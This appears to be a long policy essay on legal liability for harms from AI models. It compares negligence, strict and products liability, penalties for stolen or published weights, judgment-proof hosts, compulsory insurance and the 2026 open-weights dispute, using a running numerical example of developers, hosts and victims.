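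Ramakrishnan has since made a much longer case for negligence. In one of his examples, a developer gives a university a copy of its model's weights. The university carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may properly be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. If the developer had to pay regardless, it might stop sharing models with universities.

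This seems right when A gives the model to one carefully chosen partner. It is less convincing when A publishes the weights, because A can be almost certain that some of the people who download them will be careless. Under a negligence test, the two cases can be treated differently, because what counts as reasonable care depends on who receives the model.

He argues more broadly that strict liability would make a developer pay for all of the harm its model causes, even though the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers help nearly everyone who asks, but a few people use them to harm themselves. A developer that has to pay for every such injury may train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

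Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil would keep strict liability and have governments subsidise activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model answers the question about medicine, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered, and refusing would still reduce its liability. The government would have to subsidise particular answers to particular people, which it has neither the expertise nor the inclination to do.

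Weil's strongest reply is that if a model develops a harmful behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, there may be no precaution that a court could fault A for omitting. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

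The same reasoning could apply to publishing weights. In the numerical example, the model costs society $5 million even when A and H do everything they should. If publishing it brings only $4 million of benefits, A should keep it private. A court could reach the same conclusion under negligence, but it would have to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model, which is much harder than checking whether A ran a standard test.

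### Where products liability stops

Ramakrishnan is more open to products liability, but he stresses that it covers only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. It wouldn't apply if someone stole A's weights because A guarded them badly, if A gave a copy to an outside tester without proper checks, or if a model caused harm during A's internal work. So it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. It almost certainly wouldn't cover an open release with no commercial purpose either, whereas negligence can cover all of these cases.

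Negligence also has a gap, because American courts impose a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The stranger whose bank account was emptied might therefore have no claim, even if A was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cover actions by AI agents that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Taking money from an account without permission would usually qualify.

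Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, without requiring the claimant to find an expert. Courts already do something similar when, for example, a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. One traditional version of that doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which would defeat almost any claim about an open-weight model. He prefers a version that applies when such accidents usually result from carelessness by a class of people that includes the defendant. A, B and D might all belong to that class. The inference would help the stranger show that somebody was careless, but a court would still need evidence to decide which of them was.

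Weil, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that liability suits AI better than a tax on risky development would. Nobody can easily measure how much each lab's decisions add to the overall risk, but many harms will be traceable to a particular system and the companies behind it. Harm can often be traced this way when a closed model has good logs, but less often when someone runs a private copy. In another post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that some contributions are too remote for liability. For example, a lab might publish training details that help slower rivals catch up, and the leading labs might respond by rushing. A court could not sensibly make the first lab pay for any harm that followed.

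Another problem with every form of liability is that if A tests its model and finds a danger, it creates evidence that a claimant can later use against it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that cause harm after failing either to look for it or to hire independent investigators. He also suggests penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer was already using. These penalties would make a court's job easier, since it could compare A with another company instead of working out the right level of care from first principles.

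Even so, Ramakrishnan doesn't think such reforms would be enough. In September 2024 he favoured building on liability because mandatory safety rules might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that governments urgently need to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent experts checking their work, because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge.

### The case for strict liability

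In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes a simpler rule. American law already imposes strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, because a serious risk remains however careful people are. Porcaro thinks advanced AI now poses a similar risk to computer networks. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it.

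Under this approach, courts wouldn't have to decide what care was reasonable, so judges and juries could avoid studying the latest research on safeguards. Companies would also have a financial reason to improve their safeguards beyond the industry standard. The main legal obstacle is that courts have traditionally reserved this category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. A crashed hospital network might qualify if patients were injured, but an emptied bank account probably wouldn't. Porcaro notes that state legislatures could change this.

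The proposal works well for Porcaro's main example, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because the company that would pay also controlled every precaution. In an open chain, H and D would pay but A would not, which returns the numerical example to $6 million.

Competition between models might improve on that. If a rival's model already has safeguards as good as the ones A could add, H would save $3 million in expected losses by switching to it, so A would have to improve its own model or lose H. This pressure will be strong if A depends on hosts to spread its technology, and weak if A's model is much better than the alternatives or if most people run it privately.

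Ramakrishnan has two objections to treating AI as ultrahazardous. Courts are reluctant to apply the category to anything in common use, and dangerous capabilities are likely to become common. It is also hard to say which capabilities count. The ability to attack a power grid unaided clearly would, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software also helps people defend the grid. He adds that courts usually apply liability for ultrahazardous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. That point protects A, but it is a much weaker objection to a proposal aimed at hosts and users.

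A legislature could avoid some of the difficulty by limiting strict liability to hosts of the most capable models. It would then need another rule for A. Negligence is the obvious choice because a court can examine A's most important decisions afterwards, such as how to test the model and whether to publish it.

### Can full liability be too much?

In the numerical example, the companies could only prevent the loss or pay for it. In practice, they can also raise their prices, and the people at risk can change how they protect themselves. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has built two models that include these reactions.

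The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) describes AI providers that sell the same service to ordinary businesses, attackers and defenders. Liability raises the price for all of them. Suppose one of a provider's 10,000 customers is an attacker whom the provider can't identify and who will cause an expected loss of $200,000. Full liability adds $20 to each customer's bill, so a harmless business that was gaining only $15 from the service will leave.

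Compensation can also weaken defence, because a bank that knows the AI provider will pay for any breach has less reason to protect itself, and attacks become more profitable. In Gans's model, a higher price has the offsetting advantage of making attackers and defenders both spend less on their contest without changing how often attacks succeed, so society wastes less. The best level of liability balances these effects and is often below 100 per cent. With a single provider, and attackers' and defenders' access held fixed, it is never 100 per cent if the service is worth providing, and for some markets with many ordinary users it is zero.

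These results apply most directly to closed models, because a publisher that gives its weights away cannot raise its price. The point about compensation is also more persuasive when the victim is a bank with a security department than when it is a hospital patient, who can do almost nothing to prevent a cyberattack.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can repair some flaws before the attacker starts. Greater liability makes the bank work harder during that time. But an attacker who expects rapid repairs will hurry, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the reduction in harm, in which case partial liability may be best. If the bank's head start is long enough, though, full liability is best in Gans's main case,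 where there are few flaws to find at the outset.

If the model is open-weight, A can give defenders such a head start only before publishing it, as Z.AI did when it gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. A court deciding whether A took reasonable care could therefore consider whether A gave defenders enough time.

A third model, in De Chiara, Manna and Singh's *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, supports similar caution about making H or D pay. It compares holding an AI system's developer liable with holding its operator liable when the system confidently produces false answers. In the model, operator liability can be desirable only if it makes the operator monitor the system, and the best arrangement may change as the technology develops. In the example of A and H, if monitoring cost H $6 million instead of $1 million, H would rather face the expected $10 million loss than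 spend $6 million to reduce it by $5 million. Making H liable would then prevent no harm, but making A liable would still reduce the total cost from $10 million to $6 million.

Gans's pricing model also covers guardrails that stop attackers without hindering ordinary users. When competition is strong, society does best if every provider uses them, but each provider is tempted to drop its own if liability is too low. In the model, liability becomes redundant if the law requires every provider to use them. For open-weight models, a regulator would have to impose this requirement on hosts, including all the large ones, or customers who wanted an unguarded model would move from H to a competitor.

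## Can a company escape responsibility by giving up control?

A developer that sells access to its own model is also a host, so it can watch for misuse and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights instead, it cannot do either for other people's copies. If responsibility depends on who has control at the time of the harm, the developer is no longer responsible for monitoring those copies or switching them off.

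Suppose A and a rival, C, train equally dangerous models. A publishes its weights, while C sells access to its model. Each model is then used to attack a hospital. C could have noticed the attack and cut off the customer, but A had no way of noticing. A court that considers only who had control that day would order C, but not A, to pay damages, so C would be worse off because it kept the ability to prevent harm.

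A is also harder to identify. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't trace misuse of published weights to its source, and that people running their own copies can remove the labels marking content as AI-generated. A patient who doesn't know which model the attacker used can't sue its developer.

Few companies would publish their best model just to avoid liability, because they would lose the revenue from selling exclusive access. A developer whose model earned little but was still dangerous would be more tempted.

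### Penalties for stolen weights

Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project warned in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that penalising developers whose weights are stolen, without restricting publication, could encourage them to publish the weights, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen".

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that thieves take A's weights and cause a $500 million loss. If A is liable for theft, its expected liability is $10 million, so it will spend $4 million on security that removes the risk. But publishing the weights would remove A's liability at no cost, even though the thieves could then download them. If exclusive access to the model earns A less than $4 million, publishing is cheaper than securing the weights.

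A law that made A liable for publishing weights but not for guarding them badly would be no better, because A could neglect security and wait for a leak. Arnold recommends that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of both stolen and openly published weights, or at least a duty to keep weights secure. Treating both cases alike removes A's reason to prefer one over the other.

Nuclear law offers a precedent for holding companies responsible when they lose control through carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate.

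### Companies with too little to lose

A company can also keep control but have too little money for liability to influence it. In the earlier example, H could spend $1 million on monitoring to halve a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss. Suppose H alone is liable but has only $100 million. Its expected liability is $1 million, and monitoring would reduce that by only $0.5 million, so H does nothing. A has no reason to act either, because it isn't liable, and the total expected cost returns to $10 million.

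Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A careful company avoids liability entirely under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only becomes less likely to have to pay. The table shows how much money H must have before monitoring is worth $1 million to it:

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
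| A takes no precaution | More than $200m | More than $100m |
| A adds its safeguards | More than $500m | More than $250m |

The amounts are higher in the second row because A's safeguards reduce the liability H can expect. Under negligence, a host with $150 million would monitor if A did nothing but would stop if A adopted safeguards, even though monitoring would still prevent $2 million of expected losses.

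Real companies seem to respond to incentives like these. Akey and Appel (2019), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. They compared plants in areas where the ruling changed the law with plants where parents already had similar protection. Over five years, relative to the other plants, the affected plants' ground emissions rose by about 5 to 9 per cent, and the number of changes they made to production to reduce pollution fell by about 15 to 17 per cent. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay.

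Stricter liability can also push dangerous work into small companies. Marchand's graduate essay *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (2016) describes a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins of laws that made it easier for workers to sue over hazardous chemicals. They estimated that the laws increased the number of small companies in hazardous industries by about 20 per cent, but acknowledged that other legal changes might have contributed.

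### Shells, foreign releasers and contracts

An AI company could divide its work in the same way. California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue but apparently not their computing. One subsidiary could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a sister company could continue the training with the same amount. If each counts only its own work, neither reaches the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although a court might decide that the parent initiated the whole run. The group could then transfer the weights to a company that owns nothing else and have it publish them, so a patient who won a lawsuit against that company would collect nothing.

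A foreign releaser's money may be beyond the reach of a local court, and an anonymous releaser may be impossible to sue. The patient would then have to seek compensation from H, D or perhaps R, as Angela Bolger had to seek it from Amazon when the battery seller never appeared in court. Legislators could require R to verify who uploads the most capable models, and hold R liable as the releaser if it doesn't. But some researchers have good reasons to remain anonymous, and people can share files without a repository.

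Arnold warns that wealthy developers may also use contracts to shift blame to smaller companies that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. As with Meta's indemnity, such a contract protects the developer only up to the amount the smaller company can pay. If H has $100 million, it could pay all of a $50 million loss but only $100 million of a $1 billion loss, so A's $2 million precaution is still worthwhile against the larger one. Arnold would limit such clauses but still let developers protect their users voluntarily.

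### The last decision a company could make

The best answer to the main objection is to ask when each company could last have taken a precaution, instead of who had control on the day of the attack. H may have been able to act until minutes before the attack. A could take most of its precautions only before it uploaded the weights. Buytaert accepts that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could be the last moment anyone has meaningful control.

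Negligence law can already hold a company responsible after it gives up control, because the test is whether the company took reasonable care when it acted. Someone who releases the brake on a parked lorry can't escape liability because they weren't inside when it crashed. By the same reasoning, A can't excuse omitting its $2 million safeguards by saying that it later lost control.

A court should also consider that A gave up the ability to monitor the model by publishing it. Suppose A could have run the model itself and monitored it for $1 million. The total expected cost would have been $5 million with safeguards and monitoring, compared with $6 million if A published the model with safeguards and nobody monitored it. Publishing is therefore justified if it brings society at least $1 million more in benefits than selling access would, which a useful model could easily do. If an accident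 were ten times as likely, monitoring would reduce expected harm by $20 million and still cost $1 million, so publishing would have to bring at least $19 million more in benefits. That figure would be higher if people removed the safeguards. This test would allow most releases and become demanding only as models became more dangerous.

But somebody has to estimate those benefits and risks. Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that judges and juries with no particular expertise would end up writing the first standards. He also observes that a developer can always apply stronger safety policies to a closed model than to an open one. If courts treated every such difference as carelessness, no company could publish an open model without risking liability.

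Courts' job would be easier if regulators set standards for release in advance. A court could then check whether A had followed the standards, and estimate the benefits of publication only in unusual cases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers follow up-to-date standards for assessing risk and prepare for staged releases, because licence terms give little protection once the weights are public. It cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a ban in their licence.

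### Parents, contractors and co-defendants

Even a good test of the release decision achieves little if the releaser is a shell company. A legislature could treat companies under common direction as one, adding together their computing, knowledge and assets. If H's parent has $2 billion, having H monitor saves the group $5 million in expected liability, so the group will spend the $1 million that monitoring costs.

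Shavell notes that extending liability in this way reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the company does. That would justify including a parent that sets H's safety budget, but not an investor with a 5 per cent stake. The rule would discourage some investment by weakening limited liability. Akey and Appel found that the shares of the parents most exposed to *Bestfoods* gained about 1 per cent around the oral arguments. The rule would also not cover an independent host, however little money it had.

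The law could also make some duties impossible to delegate. A could pay a contractor to test its model, or ask a university group to upload it, but A would be liable if either did the work carelessly. This would prevent a rich company from avoiding responsibility by having a small partner publish the weights. The rule should cover testing, security and release, which A can supervise, but not monitoring by a host A has never heard of.

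Joint and several liability helps when A is careless and H can't pay in full. If H has only $100 million, it still won't monitor, but A will spend $2 million to avoid an expected bill of about $9 million. This lowers the total expected cost from $10 million to $6 million. But if A was careful, the injured people can recover only what H has.

The evidence on joint and several liability is less favourable than this calculation. Marchand reviews research on American states that restricted or abolished it. One study found fewer complications in childbirth afterwards, another found fewer deaths from certain accidents, and Marchand's own analysis found lower chemical emissions. This is possibly because claimants who can recover everything from a rich hospital sue the hospital, which then has little reason to bring in a doctor who can't pay. Similarly, a patient who can recover everything from A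 may never pursue B or H. Joint and several liability is therefore better at compensating people than at making every company careful.

### Insurance and proof of funds

A legislature could instead require H to insure against the whole $1 billion loss. If the insurer can check whether H monitors, a fair premium is $10 million without monitoring and $5 million with it, so H will monitor. If the insurer also checks A's safeguards, the premium can fall to $2 million, which gives H a reason to choose a safer model.

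But if the insurer can't check whether H monitors, H pays $10 million either way and doesn't monitor. Compulsory insurance may even reduce monitoring. Under strict liability without insurance, a host with $300 million would monitor to protect its own money, but it has no reason to once an insurer covers the whole loss.

Requiring H to hold a minimum amount of assets avoids this problem, but it excludes some companies that ought to operate. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that the best minimum is always lower than the possible loss. If H's service brings $50 million in benefits and $10 million in expected harm, society is better off with it, but a $1 billion requirement would close it and might leave only a few large cloud companies.

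Texas's experience with mandatory insurance is encouraging. In 2001 the state required oil and gas companies to buy cover for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety history. Insurers of AI hosts would have much less history to use, and past accidents may not predict the risks of newer models well.

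*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks. Trout would encourage these developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would bar a developer from using an insurer it owns alone. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or helped policyholders hide information. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

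His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), goes further and proposes a rule borrowed from nuclear law. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for certain AI catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to carry insurance. This would stop A from escaping liability by using a host that can't pay. But if A alone is liable, H has no reason to monitor, and the total expected cost rises from $5 million to $6 million. A's insurer could insist that hosts of a closed model monitor it, but the insurer has no contract with people who download published weights.

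### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Most of these remedies would make publishing weights more expensive, and much of the technology industry opposes new restrictions on publishing them. In July 2026, after reports that American officials might restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models, companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

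The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They say open weights also increase competition among model developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, and help customers avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories accept that a developer can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

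The letter favours protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". That works reasonably well for a hosted model, which its developer can correct or withdraw. But if harm is first demonstrated after A publishes the model, A has already lost most of its ability to respond.

Both sides have commercial interests. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as NVIDIA. Closed labs could benefit from rules that burden their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks has raised this concern.

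Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, posted a reply to the letter on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to protect people.

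Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. This fits the approach of judging a company by its last decision before it gives up control, because the company can still withhold the weights at that point. Mandatory testing doesn't determine who pays if a model passes the tests and then injures someone.

The benefits of open weights are a strong reason not to make these rules as strict for every model as they need to be for the most dangerous ones. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes publishing the most capable models, recognises that open weights permit private use, independent audits, reproducible research and adaptation to neglected languages. Open weights also make users less dependent on suppliers. When Anthropic had to switch off two models in June, a company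 running its own copy of an open-weight model could have carried on.

Liability could also drive releases abroad. Suppose it persuades A to keep its model closed, and H switches to a foreign open-weight model without comparable safeguards. The total expected cost rises from $5 million to $6 million if H monitors, and to $10 million if H doesn't monitor because it has too little money. Legislators can limit this effect by making H and D responsible wherever the model came from. A foreign developer that wants local hosts would then have some reason to make its model safer, though this would do little about private copies.

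### Exemptions for small and non-commercial releasers

To protect open-source work, Arnold suggests letting developers apply for a safe harbour (protection from liability on certain conditions), or limiting strict liability to the largest developers. Arnold also proposes subsidised platforms where researchers could work with models securely.

It would be better to exempt models that are too weak to cause severe harm, whoever publishes them, than to exempt publishers based only on their size or purpose. A size exemption would let A give its most dangerous model to a small company to publish, and a purpose exemption would cover a non-profit that published the same model. For more capable models, a small or non-commercial publisher could avoid strict liability if it passed independent tests, reported incidents and was not acting for a larger company, but it would still be liable for carelessness.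 Governments could subsidise the tests, which would take a much larger share of a university's budget than of Meta's.

People injured by an exempt model might still have nobody to sue. Some American states have dealt with a similar problem by creating funds for the victims of uninsured drivers, and Shavell notes that motor insurers contribute to New Jersey's fund. The largest AI developers and hosts could pay into a similar one.
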